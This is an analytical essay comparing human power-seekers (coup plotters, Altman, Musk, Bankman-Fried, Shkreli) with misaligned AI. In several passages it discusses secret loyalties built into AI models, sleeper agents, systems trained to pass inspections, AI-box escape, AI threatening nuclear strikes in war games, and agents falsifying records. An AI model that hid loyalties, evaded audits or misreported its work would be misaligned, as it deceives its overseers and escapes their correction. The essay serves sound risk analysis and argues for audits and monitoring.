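Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, give reasons to expect that people who seize power are much more likely than others to have malevolent traits. They argue that highly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic people often rise to power, and that dictators with these traits were involved in some of the greatest catastrophes in history. They worry most about what such a person could do with advanced technology. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from malevolent actors* lists four traits of concern, the dark triad (narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism) and sadism, and reports Althaus and Baumann's suggestion that better measures of these traits would help.

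History supports the claim that cruel rulers can do enormous harm, but it is a poor guide to how closely ruthlessness in taking power correlates with cruelty in using it. The most notorious dictators are notorious because of the harm they did, so a historian estimating the correlation would also have to count the people who seized power and then governed tolerably. It is also hard to separate a ruler's character from the effects of holding unlimited power.

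Advanced AI could change who has the opportunity to seize power. *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson's summary of a report he wrote with colleagues, names the leaders of top AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to attempt a coup. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds foreign enemies. They would find a cyber-attack especially attractive because it could give them control of a country's automated weapons as well as disable those weapons.

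*AI-enabled coups* describes three ways AI could let a plotter seize power without relying on soldiers, officials and workers who might refuse to help. First, systems that obey only one leader could replace the people whose cooperation the leader now needs. Second, systems could have secret loyalties. A chief executive might order a company's AI workforce to build a secret loyalty into the next generation of models, which would pass it on to their successors until some of them were running military equipment. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide their real goals until they can act on them, but only as demonstrations. Third, a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a coup, design weapons or break into military networks. They might not need a whole army, since past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions.

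The group that matters is therefore much smaller than humanity. Its members were selected for their posts, and those who decided to use their posts for a coup would be an even more selected group. How they got control also matters. One LessWrong commenter argued that if thieves steal a powerful model, the people in charge of it will be the kind who break into companies or governments, and that good security would leave better people in charge.

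Making a coup easier would lead more people to attempt one, but the typical usurper would be less terrible. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) cites the view that many people would take control of humanity if they could do so securely. If AI made it so easy that the least restrained 15.9% of people would try, instead of 2.3%, there would be about seven times as many willing usurpers. With a perfect correlation, their average score in the example would rise from −2.4 to −1.5.

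### Would an AI system have anything like human restraint?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes the opposing case in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026). ASI, or artificial superintelligence, is AI far more capable than people. Byrnes argues that an AI system able to found companies or invent new sciences must find actions that work either by imitating skilled people or by searching for whatever actions bring about a result it prefers.

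Byrnes thinks that the second method makes a system ruthless unless programmers find a way to prevent it. If the goal is for someone to be happy, the system searches for whatever makes that most probable, which may be drugging them by force. If the system is penalised for lying, it learns that getting caught lying is bad. Byrnes attributes the good behaviour of today's language models to imitation, which doesn't have this problem because most of the people a model imitates are not ruthless. He doesn't find that behaviour reassuring, because he doubts that imitation alone can take an AI system far beyond what people already know.

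People also plan for results, so something must hold them back. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes attributes much of human restraint to a drive he calls Approval Reward. We feel good when someone we're dealing with seems pleased with us, and also when we only imagine their approval. Someone saving for a car feels proud of saving months before buying it. The same drive makes people take pride in following rules when nobody is watching. On his account, a robot whose owner rewards it for following rules would instead learn to want its owner to notice it following them.

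Whether future AI will have such a drive depends on how engineers build it. Language models have picked up something like this drive from human writing, and Byrnes takes no position on whether they would keep it as they become more powerful. Agents that learn mainly by reinforcement would have it only if programmers put it in, which nobody yet knows how to do.

Several readers thought Byrnes had left out an intermediate possibility, in which a model starts by imitating people and keeps human-like goals as it gets better at pursuing them. One commenter thought it more than 50% likely that continuing to train such systems in good character, alongside their other training, would keep them nice.

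Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which millions of language models are sealed in a box for thousands of years and expected to make the kind of progress people have made since 30,000 BC. He argued that the models would have to keep changing their own weights as they learned, and that they would need some way to select which new ideas to keep. Their errors would pile up without a test of success, but as they learned from such a test, what they had learned from people would count for less and less. The commenter replied that people also learn throughout their lives and interpret new experiences through values they already have, which often strengthens those values.

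The behavior of current models can't settle this disagreement, which is about systems that go on learning for much longer. If Byrnes is right, a superintelligent AI would be far more dangerous than an ordinary person with the same power, but it might not be much more dangerous than the person who would actually seize that power. Byrnes argues that Approval Reward restrains most people, but he makes a possible exception for some sociopaths, and Althaus and Baumann expect people with such traits to be common among those who seize power.

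### How bad each takeover could be

One of Davidson's critics on LessWrong argued that an AI takeover is much more likely than a human one to end in human extinction, because almost no competent person has extinction as a goal. Even a callous ruler usually wants something from other people, since most human desires beyond physical needs, such as the desire to be loved or feared, require other people to exist.

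Another commenter replied that nobody has ever had enough power to test this. Past conquerors needed followers, so they had a practical reason to keep some people alive and reasonably content. A ruler with capable AI systems would not need followers, and might even find AI companions more satisfying. The critic still saw a great difference between tyranny and extinction, because people who survive a tyranny may one day end it. That is less likely if AI systems guard the tyrant. Commenters also suspected that advanced AI could free human rulers from the limits of having one body and a limited lifespan.

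In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales distinguishes three ways AI systems could disempower people. Domination means that AI systems have illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation means that people lose the ability to build a good life, for example because they are deprived of food, shelter or social ties. Disenfranchisement means that humanity as a whole no longer influences how civilisation develops. A human dictator could do the first two to nearly everyone, but not the third, because on Bales's definition humanity keeps its influence even when a single human decides everything. This difference does little to help the people living under the dictator, but it matters to those who care most about whether the distant future reflects any human values at all.

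The worst outcomes may come from people. Davidson and several commenters worry about rulers who would inflict suffering out of hatred or for pleasure, and some commenters would prefer extinction to life under such a ruler. An AI system indifferent to humans might kill everyone for their resources, but it would have no particular reason to torture them. Two people who agree on every probability can therefore disagree about which takeover is worse, depending on whether they fear extinction or endless cruelty more.

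A reply to Byrnes gives some grounds for hope about human rulers. With obedient superintelligent AI, being good to people would require almost no sacrifice, since the ruler could tell the AI to improve everyone's life and choose among its proposals. Such a ruler would need only slightly more goodwill than malice to do this. The argument applies to someone who is merely selfish, but not to a sadist or to someone who sincerely believes that certain people deserve to suffer.

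### How likely each takeover is

None of this establishes how probable either takeover is, and ranking the threats requires both probability and harm. Suppose a human takeover would be twice as bad as an AI takeover but only a quarter as likely. The AI takeover would then be the greater risk, although anyone forced to choose one of them should choose the AI takeover.

Bales doubts that AI systems will seek power insatiably. He argues that the most radical kinds of human disempowerment would require AI systems to become extremely powerful, and that the case for expecting this is speculative. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that concentrated power in people's hands does not by itself show that a catastrophe would follow, and that anyone who predicts one must also explain how the power becomes harmful and why nobody can correct it.

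Some people think that both kinds of takeover are very unlikely. One participant in an online debate estimated a less than 0.001% chance that a single person or AI agent will have much more power than all others combined within the next ten years. The participant called this figure a guess, but noted that even Elon Musk's fortune, then about $765 billion, was only about 0.5% of the value of all listed companies.

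Such a low figure may be reasonable for one person suddenly dominating the whole world, but it is much less relevant to a coup in one country, which requires far less power. Wealth is also a poor measure of the danger, because a coup leader needs control of the right forces at the right moment, which a head of state or a general may have without being rich.

### Why the two threats are not independent

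A person who needs AI to seize power needs it to obey them. This is the basis of Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that surpasses people at practically every kind of intellectual work. An operator can't rely on an AGI to carry out a long plan if the AGI doesn't share the operator's aims. Progress in making AI systems do what their operators want therefore tends to reduce the risk of an AI takeover and increase the risk of a human one.

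They don't think the trade-off is unavoidable, because it depends on whose aims the system serves. An AGI that gave weight to everyone's interests would be of little use to someone plotting to seize power. Partial control could combine both dangers if the system obeyed well enough to help with one catastrophic crime but not well enough to stay under control afterwards.

Giving AI systems firm values of their own, so that they refuse to help with a coup, also carries a risk. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that people might be unable to change those values if they turned out to be mistaken. Making a system resist bad operators more firmly may also make it more resistant to good operators who are trying to correct it.

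The connection also affects how to add up the risks. Davidson wrote that even if a human takeover were only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, preventing a human takeover would be worthwhile because so few people work on it. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* objected that a human takeover might then be desirable. The commenter argued that if it reduced the future's value by 10% but ended the race that makes an AI takeover likely, it would be preferable whenever the chance of an AI takeover was above 10%.

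The objection fails if a coup succeeds only in the situations where AI was safe anyway. Suppose AI systems are equally likely to obey their operators or to pursue aims of their own. Without a coup, the risk of an AI takeover is 5% if they obey and 35% if they pursue their own aims. An AI takeover is a total loss, and a human takeover is a 10% loss. The following figures, also invented, give the expected loss.

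| | AI systems obey | AI systems have their own aims | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coup attempted | 5% | 35% | 20% |
| Coup attempted | 10% | 90% | 50% |

The plotter can win only if the AI systems obey, and in that case the coup causes a loss of 10% to avoid a loss of 5%. Looking only at the 20% average would make the coup seem worthwhile. If the AI systems have their own aims, the attempt gives them weapons and authority, and in this example raises the chance that they take over to 90%. The plotter would also struggle to use people to keep the AI systems in check, because most people would oppose the coup.

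The size of the effect depends on the invented 90%, but the direction is plausible. Someone plotting a coup might train AI systems to hide their loyalties and pass inspections, and a misaligned system would need the same skills. Several precautions therefore work against both threats, including audits for hidden loyalties, monitoring of AI systems, and security that stops insiders from tampering with training. Other policies may help with one threat and worsen the other. For example, putting all advanced AI development into a single government project could slow a reckless race, but it would also give whoever ran the project a much better chance of seizing power.

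In some cases it may be unclear whether a person or an AI system has seized power. Commenters on *AI-enabled coups* imagined AI systems that help a person seize a country, then keep that person in office because a human leader helps them deal with other governments. In this scenario, the leader believes the AI systems are tools, but the AI systems are certain to end up in control.

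## Who has described people and companies as dangerous AI systems, and why?

Some writers describe a company or its leader as the kind of AI that people fear, for at least four reasons. Some want to make the risk from AI vivid with a familiar example. Others want to show that courts and regulators can't control a powerful organisation, and so would struggle to control a powerful AI system. Others argue that companies are the real danger and AI is a distraction, and some mainly want to criticise a person. These purposes need different evidence. A familiar example only has to resemble the AI it illustrates, but a writer who calls AI a distraction also has to show that AI isn't dangerous.

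### Companies as runaway AI

In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2017) compared technology companies to an AI system that Elon Musk had imagined. The system's task is to pick strawberries, and as it redesigns itself to do the job better, it might destroy civilisation and cover the Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang thought technology companies were similar because every start-up would like to grow exponentially and destroy its competitors until it has a monopoly. He cited Facebook's old motto, "Move fast and break things", and Uber, which he said persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and then deducted the payments from their earnings.

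Chiang's main concept is insight, the ability to recognise patterns in one's own behaviour. He found it odd that an AI could solve problems no human could but never consider whether its plan was a good idea. Then he decided that corporations already behave this way. The people who run them are presumably capable of insight, but the market doesn't reward them for using it. He wanted companies to rethink how they practise capitalism without abandoning it, and he worried most about the concentration of power in Google, Facebook and Amazon.

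Chiang accepted that people who warned about superintelligence were probably sincere, but he denied that their fears reflected a real threat. He wrote that billionaires such as Musk and Bill Gates assume a superintelligent AI will stop at nothing "because that's the attitude they adopted".

In the same month, another science fiction writer, Charles Stross, told a hackers' congress in Leipzig that corporations are "very old, very slow AIs" (published as Stross 2018, *Dude, you broke the future!*). He argued that corporations are artificial but the law treats them as persons, that they pursue goals, and that they can replace the people inside them much as a body replaces its cells. He compared them to the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that tries to turn all the metal in the solar system into paperclips because making them is its only goal. On this view, Tesla maximizes batteries, SpaceX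 maximizes the payload it puts into orbit, and SolarCity maximized solar panels.

Stross added that all companies share the goal of revenue, because a company without it goes bust or a competitor buys it. AI researchers call this pattern instrumental convergence, meaning that agents with different final goals tend to pursue the same intermediate ones.

Much of the talk is about why governments fail to control companies. Stross credited regulators with seat belts and safer cars, but he described two ways they fail. An industry can capture its regulator, often because the people who understand a complex technology are mostly insiders. His example was the US communications regulator, whose head had been a lawyer for the telephone company Verizon. Regulators can also be too slow. The European Union's rule on cookie notices took effect in 2011, when websites already had other ways to track their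 visitors, and Uber was eight years old when a European court ruled that it was a taxi service. Stross expected the law to cope even worse with true AI systems, which would change faster than companies do.

This argument is reasonable, and it doesn't require companies to resemble AI systems in any deep way. If courts need eight years to classify a taxi firm, they will probably be too slow for an AI system that changes every few months. The claim that companies are maximizers is weaker. The paperclip story depends on the AI having only one goal, but companies, as Stross conceded, have several at once, including the wishes of whoever is in charge.

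Stross saw little evidence that human-like, self-directed AI was coming, but he used the history of corporations to predict how newer AI technology would affect society, which suggests he thought that technology mattered. Readers easily confused his purpose with Chiang's. O'Reilly's *Four short links* (2018) summed up his talk as "don't worry about AI", on the grounds that corporations are already the runaway artificial entity.

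Later writers have repeated the comparison. Mishra's *Corporations as Paperclip Maximizers* (2025), an essay about AI and learning, revived Stross's version. O'Reilly's *Strawberry Fields Forever* used Musk's strawberry story in discussing the fight over OpenAI's board, under the line "We don't need AI to destroy the world."

### Alexander's reply to Chiang

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander answered Chiang in 2018 in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, on his blog Slate Star Codex. He agreed that companies resemble future AI systems, because both relentlessly pursue one measure while ignoring most of what people value. For example, Facebook's employees know that people enjoy seeing their friends in person, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge.

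Alexander objected to using the resemblance as evidence against AI risk. Fusion power plants would work much like stars, but nobody concludes that stars are the real fusion plants and that there will never be any others. He also objected to the claim that technologists were projecting their own faults onto AI. A patient who says that her husband hates their children may be right rather than projecting. He added that such resemblances are easy to invent. For example, a critic could say that Einstein, a superstar who drew resources away from the humanities, imagined black holes in his own image.

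Chiang's explanation also had a factual problem. According to Alexander, the theory that superintelligent AI could be dangerous came from Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who Alexander thought was living in Chicago at the time. Silicon Valley's billionaires took it up later.

Even if Chiang was right about the billionaires, his explanation could only cancel the evidence that their warnings provide. Suppose that a reader starts with a 10% estimate that superintelligent AI is a serious danger, and believes that technologists would be three times as likely to issue warnings if the danger were real. On hearing the warnings, the reader should raise the estimate to

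$$\frac{0.1 \times 3}{0.1 \times 3 + 0.9 \times 1} = 25\%$$

If Chiang then persuades the reader that technologists would have issued the same warnings anyway, the 3 becomes a 1 and the estimate returns to 10%. To lower it further, the reader would need an independent reason to think AI is safe.

Chiang briefly offered two such reasons. He wrote that superintelligence is so poorly defined that it could take almost any form, such as a benevolent genie or a mathematician who only proves theorems. One of Alexander's readers replied that this argument is self-defeating, because if superintelligence could take any of a billion forms, nobody should assume most of them are safe. Chiang also noted that the techniques behind AlphaGo Zero, a program that had taught itself to play the board game Go, were no use for physical tasks. That point concerned one program in 2017 and is weak evidence about later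 systems.

His own essay answers his puzzle about insight. If a company full of people who know better can still do harm, knowing better isn't enough to change what a decision-maker does. The same seems to be true of some AI systems. In Payne's war games, for example, Claude stated doubts about escalation but still threatened a nuclear strike.

Several readers thought Alexander had missed the point. One, komponisto, wrote that Chiang's argument was "really about capitalism, not AI". On this reading, Chiang says capitalism is dangerous for the same reasons billionaires think AI is, which is no argument against AI being dangerous too. Another reader suggested worrying about both capitalism and AI. A third thought Chiang's concerns were part of AI risk, since those most likely to build a very powerful AI are companies that care mostly about money.

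These readers are right about most of the essay. Its examples and its remedy concern companies, and Alexander's reply doesn't show that Chiang was wrong about them. But Chiang did make the claim that Alexander attacked, that the fears don't reflect a real threat. Alexander is right that the comparison can't support that claim. If anything, the comparison slightly supports the fears, since it shows how a narrow goal can override the better judgment of the people pursuing it.

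Other readers asked why Chiang and Stross had singled out corporations. One argued that any economic system can reward the wrong things, and that systems that use state force more freely are probably worse. This is a fair objection to blaming capitalism in particular, but it doesn't affect Stross's point about slow regulators.

Chiang later made the kind of argument Alexander had asked for. The University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* describes an essay in which he disputed that AI programs could keep designing better versions of themselves indefinitely. That argument has to be judged on facts about AI. In an interview he also repeated his older theme that most fears about technology are really fears about how capitalism will use it.

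### The language used about Sam Altman

In April 2026 the *New Yorker* published an investigation of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who had spoken to more than 100 people. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Marantz said they had found a pattern of many small incidents rather than one conclusive piece of evidence. Nearly all the accusations are ordinary ones of dishonesty. The following examples come from Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*, Slashdot's *Omissions, Deceptions, Lying. The New Yorker Asks* and Gizmodo's *Anonymous Sources Detail Sam Altman’s Alleged Untrustworthiness in New Report*.

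| Charge against Altman | Who makes it | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| He showed a "consistent pattern" of bad conduct, with "Lying" first on the list | Memos by Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder | Altman says he was too much of a "conflict avoider", especially early in his career |
| He denied that a deal with Microsoft contained a certain clause, even after hearing it read aloud | Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic | Altman says he doesn't remember this |
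| He lost his post at the start-up investor Y Combinator because its partners mistrusted him | People who spoke to the *New Yorker* | Y Combinator's leaders say they asked him to choose between it and OpenAI |
| OpenAI promised a safety team 20% of its computing power and gave it 1–2%, keeping better chips for profitable work | People who worked on or with the team | OpenAI disputes that it reserved the better chips |
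| He told US officials that China had begun a "Manhattan Project" for AI, and never supplied evidence | An intelligence official | Altman doesn't recall putting it in exactly that way |

Some of the people interviewed commented on Altman's character as well as particular incidents. An unnamed board member said that he combined a strong wish to be liked with "almost a sociopathic lack of concern" for the consequences of deceiving someone. Landymore, in *Inside Sources Say Sam Altman Is a Sociopath*, turned this into a stronger claim, that Altman was literally a sociopath. The programmer Aaron Swartz, who died in 2013, reportedly did call him a sociopath in conversation with a friend. None of these remarks is a clinical diagnosis. The word comes from psychology, not AI safety, and Byrnes applied it to AI when he predicted that superintelligent AI would be a "ruthless sociopath".

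People who know Altman explain his conduct in different ways. Sue Yoon, a former board member, called him "not this Machiavellian villain" but someone too caught up in his own self-belief. Farrow said he didn't come away thinking Altman was a villain either, and that Altman often seems to believe what he is saying at the time. After the article appeared, Altman wrote that he was "not proud of being conflict-averse", which he said had caused great pain for him and OpenAI. He also regretted how he handled the conflict with the board that dismissed him in 2023.

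In the passages these accounts quote, one remark does compare Altman to a dangerous AI. A technology executive who had worked with him called him "unbelievably persuasive" and said that watching him outmanoeuvre people after his dismissal was like watching "an A.G.I. breaking out of the box". The phrase refers to a thought experiment in which a very capable AI, confined to a secure computer, has to talk a human into letting it out. Researchers usually expect the AI to succeed easily.

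Mowshowitz used the remark to make AI risk vivid. He asked readers to consider what a sufficiently advanced intelligence could do, or help a person do, if a person can be that persuasive. The comparison is a fair way to raise the question, but the episode is weak evidence of what a confined AI could achieve. A confined AI would have only argument, while Altman had loyal staff, rich investors and a job offer from Microsoft, and by his own account spent more than twelve hours a day on the phone. His opponents also helped him. Farrow said in The Verge's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth* that investors backed Altman partly because the board had told them so little.

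Likening AI to a familiar product can make the danger seem smaller as well as larger. In 2015 Altman wrote that a superhuman AI might wipe people out simply because it didn't care about them. By 2025, according to Farrow and Marantz, he was comparing misaligned AI to the algorithms that tempt people to waste time on Instagram. Marantz thought Altman had redefined the problem to suit a new sales pitch. Altman has answered the general charge of inconsistency by saying that his views have evolved and that he had to adapt to changing circumstances.

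Critics can argue against Altman's power without describing him in AI terms. Marcus (2026), in *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth*, asks whether anyone would want Altman alone to decide whether to release a model that could enable a massive biological or cyber attack. That would be a good question about any chief executive, even an honest one.

Jacobin's *The Hollow Crown of ChatGPT’s Head Honcho* (2026) doubts that the individual leader matters much, because the industry will demand scale and speed whoever leads it. Farrow partly agrees. He told The Verge that other AI companies have also watered down their safety commitments, but he considers Altman's reputation for dishonesty extraordinary even by Silicon Valley's standards. If Jacobin is right, replacing Altman would change little. Farrow also mentions remedies that don't depend on who is in charge, such as safety tests before release,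 written records of internal investigations and legal protection for whistleblowers.

### Musk and Bankman-Fried

Stross applied the word "maximizer" to Musk's companies, not to Musk himself. His only comment on Musk was that his alarm about AI was "curiously mirror-blind", meaning that Musk failed to see the same danger in his own businesses. Chiang directed his criticism at billionaires and Silicon Valley in general.

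The charge became more personal as others repeated it. Boing Boing's *Ted Chiang* (2017) called Musk's fear of AI "a projection of his repressed terror of runaway corporations" in its headline. Chiang himself had said nearly the opposite, that the billionaires weren't terrified of ruthless companies because they saw nothing wrong with ruthlessness while they were the ones practising it. The headline criticises Musk by diagnosing him, and it offers no evidence about what he privately feels.

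In November 2022, days after Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described him as a maximizer without mentioning AI. (A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.) In *Sam Bankman-Fried and the geometry of conscience*, Aaronson criticised him for valuing money linearly, so that a second billion dollars counts for as much as the first. Someone who values money this way should prefer a 50% chance of $15 billion and a 50% chance of nothing to a guaranteed $1 billion, because the gamble is worth $7.5 billion on average.

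Repeating such gambles is disastrous. Suppose someone keeps staking everything on a bet with a 60% chance of doubling the money and a 40% chance of losing it all. Each bet raises the expected fortune by 20%, so after ten bets the average outcome is 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, times the original stake. But the chance of having any money left is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Aaronson would have advised Bankman-Fried to value money logarithmically, so that each doubling counts equally and losing everything is infinitely bad. A person who follows that rule never takes a bet that could end in ruin.

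Aaronson criticized a rule for valuing money that Bankman-Fried had openly advocated, without calling him an AI. This makes the criticism clearer, because readers can check whether Bankman-Fried held the rule and work out where it leads. But the rule explains only part of what happened. Aaronson treated the alleged use of customers' deposits as a separate wrong, and within days he added that he understood Bankman-Fried's psychology much less well than he had thought. He now saw impulsiveness, cynicism and apparent lying in the story, none of which follows from the rule.

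## Is calling a named person a misaligned AI an argument or a rhetorical device?

Unlike Aaronson's criticism of Bankman-Fried, calling somebody a misaligned AI invites readers to infer something about a machine that nobody has built from a person whose conduct they know, or the reverse. The comparison is an argument if it gives a reason to believe something new about either one, and a rhetorical device if it only transfers a feeling from one to the other, though many comparisons do some of both.

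### What an argument by analogy needs

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets out the usual form of an argument from analogy. Two things, the source and the target, are alike in some known respects. The source has a further feature, so the target plausibly has that feature too, or a similar one. In 1785, for example, the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have inhabitants because, like Earth, they orbit the sun, get their light from it and turn on an axis, and several have moons.

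Counting similarities is a poor way to judge such an argument. For example, the relation "has the same colour as" between swans is like "has the same length as" between line segments, because everything matches itself and two things that match a third also match each other. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but that is no reason to think line segments of the same length do.

The philosopher Paul Bartha judges an analogy by two conditions instead of counting likenesses. In the source, the known likenesses must be clearly connected to the further feature that the analogy is used to infer in the target. There must also be reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the target, and no difference between source and target that would prevent it.

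Geometry offers a clean example. Of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area. Is the cube likewise the largest of all boxes with a given surface area? Rectangles and boxes differ in many ways, so it helps to start with the reason for the first result. A fixed perimeter fixes the sum of a rectangle's two side lengths, and positive numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. A box with edges $a$, $b$ and $c$ has faces of area $ab$, $bc$ and $ca$, and a fixed surface area fixes their sum. Their product is

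$$(ab)(bc)(ca) = (abc)^2$$

which is the square of the volume. The volume is therefore largest when the three areas are equal, which makes the box a cube. The analogy succeeds because the reason carries over, however different the shapes look.

Some similarities weaken an argument from analogy. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars is more like Antarctica today than it was 3.5 billion years ago, when it was warmer. But cold makes life harder, so the argument is stronger for ancient Mars.

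An analogy meant only to show that a claim deserves investigation also needs much less support than one meant to make the claim more probable. Bartha (2020) agrees with the philosopher John Norton that no universal formal rule separates good analogies from bad ones. A reader therefore has to look at the facts of each case.

### A satire and the court record

*Examples of human-level AI running unaligned* (Sortale, 2021) presents two living businessmen as AI systems and turns their names into acronyms. They are Martin Shkreli, a hedge fund manager who became a drug company executive, and Elon Musk. Sortale called the piece a "fever dream based on hearsay" and disclaimed any truth in it, so reading it as journalism would be unfair. But it ends with three conclusions about AI, which need true premises to persuade anyone.

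In the story, S.H.K.R.E.L.I. starts with less than $10 million and bets against drug companies' shares. It then gains a monopoly on a drug for a rare disease, raises the price fiftyfold, and boasts about it until a furious public gets the government to crack down on the whole industry. Share prices fall and the bets pay off. Because the law allows all this, the government has to search its past for another crime to jail it.

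The real drug was Daraprim, which treats toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection that can kill people with weak immune systems. The main official accounts come from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition regulator, which brought a civil case over the drug, and the US Department of Justice, whose *Martin Shkreli Sentenced to Seven Years’ Imprisonment for Multi-Million Dollar Fraud Scheme* describes a separate criminal case.

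| Sortale's story | Official accounts |
|---|---|
| He bet against drug shares before raising the price | Neither account mentions such bets |
| He raised the price 50 times | It rose from $17.50 to $750 a tablet, about 43 times |
| The law allowed all of it | The FTC and several states sued in January 2020, and a court found an illegal scheme in January 2022 |
| The government searched for some crime to jail him for | A jury convicted him in 2017 of fraud committed between 2009 and 2014 |
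| His gains were legal, and compensation was never likely | The court ordered him to give up $64.6 million |

The claim about the law was already doubtful when Sortale made it, because the civil case had begun eighteen months earlier. It is partly true, because the court did not rule that a high price was illegal in itself. It condemned a scheme that protected the price increase by keeping cheaper generic versions off the market. Shkreli lost his appeal in January 2024. His company and another of its executives had separately agreed to a $40 million settlement in 2021, according to Kozol.

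It is harder to tell whether prosecutors went after Shkreli because he was hated. Straube (2018), in *“Pharma Bro” Martin Shkreli Gets Seven Years for Securities Fraud*, dates his notoriety to the price rise of 2015, so he had committed the fraud before the public knew who he was. Prosecutors therefore did not invent the crime because he was hated, but they may still have chosen to investigate him for that reason. Newsday's *'Pharma Bro' sentenced to seven years in prison* reports that the sentencing judge said she had not taken his outside behaviour into account, but she was explaining the sentence, not the prosecutors' decision to charge him.

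Shkreli rejected the idea in court. "There is no conspiracy to take down Martin Shkreli," he said, adding that he had done it himself (TheBlaze's *Pharma bro Martin Shkreli sentenced to seven years on fraud charges* (2018)). He was asking the judge for leniency, so his statement is weak evidence. The size of the fraud is better evidence against Sortale's remark that everyone commits some crime at some stage. Shkreli used false statements to raise more than $8 million for two hedge funds.

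E.L.O.N., the second character, is "mostly aligned". It improves road transport and rockets, then uses its fame to promote an unregulated financial commodity and profits at the expense of people who buy late. Sortale gives no evidence for this accusation and doesn't name the commodity. Investors made a similar accusation in a lawsuit over Musk's promotion of the cryptocurrency Dogecoin, and a federal judge in New York dismissed the case in 2024. The Musk half of the satire therefore can't support any conclusion about AI that depends on the accusation being true.

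### Do Sortale's conclusions follow?

Sortale's first conclusion is that a misaligned superhuman AI would do even more damage than these human-level ones. Bartha's first condition requires a connection between ability and harm in Shkreli's case, but raising a price takes no special intelligence. Shkreli could do so much harm because he controlled a drug that sick people urgently needed and kept competitors out. The judge in the civil case noted that some patients must receive Daraprim within hours (Law & Crime), so they could hardly wait for a cheaper version.

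A more capable schemer could plausibly find more such opportunities, or better ways to keep competitors out, but one man's case can't show how harm grows with ability. It also can't show that a superhuman AI would have aims like his, which is the main point of disagreement. The case supports only the conditional claim that a system far more capable than Shkreli could do more harm if it cared as little about patients and gained similar control. The story is a reason to investigate that possibility, but it provides almost no evidence about how probable it is.

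The second conclusion, that an AI perfectly aligned with one person or group can be a menace to everyone else, is much stronger. The criminal case illustrates it better than the satire does. Evan Greebel was a lawyer for Retrophin, a drug company that Shkreli ran. A jury convicted Greebel of conspiring with Shkreli in two schemes, one of which used Retrophin's money to pay off investors who had lost money in Shkreli's hedge funds. Greebel served Shkreli's aims well but betrayed the company that was his client, so whether he was "aligned" depends on whose aims one has in mind.

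A skilled helper who adopts one person's aims makes that person better at harming others. The main difference between a lawyer and an AI system strengthens this conclusion, because a lawyer can refuse to help and may go to prison for agreeing, while a perfectly obedient AI would not refuse and would not face prison. The claim of "a menace to humanity as a whole" needs more support, since Greebel's help harmed a company and its investors. But the basic point holds, and it doesn't depend on comparing Shkreli to a computer.

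Sortale's third conclusion is that the examples refute the claim that human institutions could cope with a superhuman AI. The reasoning is that if institutions can't stop a man, they have no chance against something much more capable. This argument depends on institutions having failed to stop the man, and the record on that is mixed.

Institutions were slow to act. The price rise was public in 2015, but the FTC and the states did not sue until 2020, and the court did not rule until 2022. The judge, Denise Cote, found from recorded calls that Shkreli had continued to control the company from prison (Associated Press, *‘Pharma Bro’ Martin Shkreli ordered to return $64M, barred from drug industry*, 2022). The court ordered the repayment under a New York statute because a Supreme Court ruling prevented the FTC from obtaining it under federal law (Gibson Dunn, *Federal Court Imposes Penalties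 on Former CEO and Large Shareholder*).

Cote also banned Shkreli from the drug industry for life. In October 2026 the FTC and seven states asked the court to hold him in contempt for breaking the ban. They allege that he traded shares in at least 60 drug companies and broadcast his opinions about how those companies were run, according to CNBC's *Martin Shkreli violated lifetime pharma industry ban, FTC and states say*. Shkreli called the Trump administration's part in the case "very surprising" (The Washington Times (2026)). The alleged trades date from after his release from prison in 2022, so they don't support Sortale's story about 2015, even though some were similar bets against drug companies that he criticised on livestreams.

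Courts did eventually condemn the scheme, order repayment and impose a ban, which is more than Sortale allowed for. But this took over six years, even against one famous man who made no secret of the price. That delay supports Stross's point about slow regulators. These penalties apply less well to AI, but an operator can switch off an AI system without a trial. The case is therefore decent evidence that courts alone would be too slow, but weak evidence about institutions that could act before the harm.

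The satire leaves out a useful parallel between Shkreli's fraud and AI misalignment. When his first hedge fund lost money, he sent his investors invented reports of large profits. They had given him a task and relied on him to tell them how it was going. An AI system that hides its failures from the people checking its work would be doing the same thing, and some agents in OpenAI's July 2026 incident did falsify records. Sortale treated the fraud as a pretext and built the story around the price rise, which caused more outrage but has less to do with misalignment.

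### Why a familiar case can help

Sortale wrote the satire because warnings about superhuman AI had never made sense "at a gut level". That is a respectable reason to use a comparison, since most people find a story about a drug company easier to follow than a discussion of objective functions. A writer who refuses all analogies may lose these readers.

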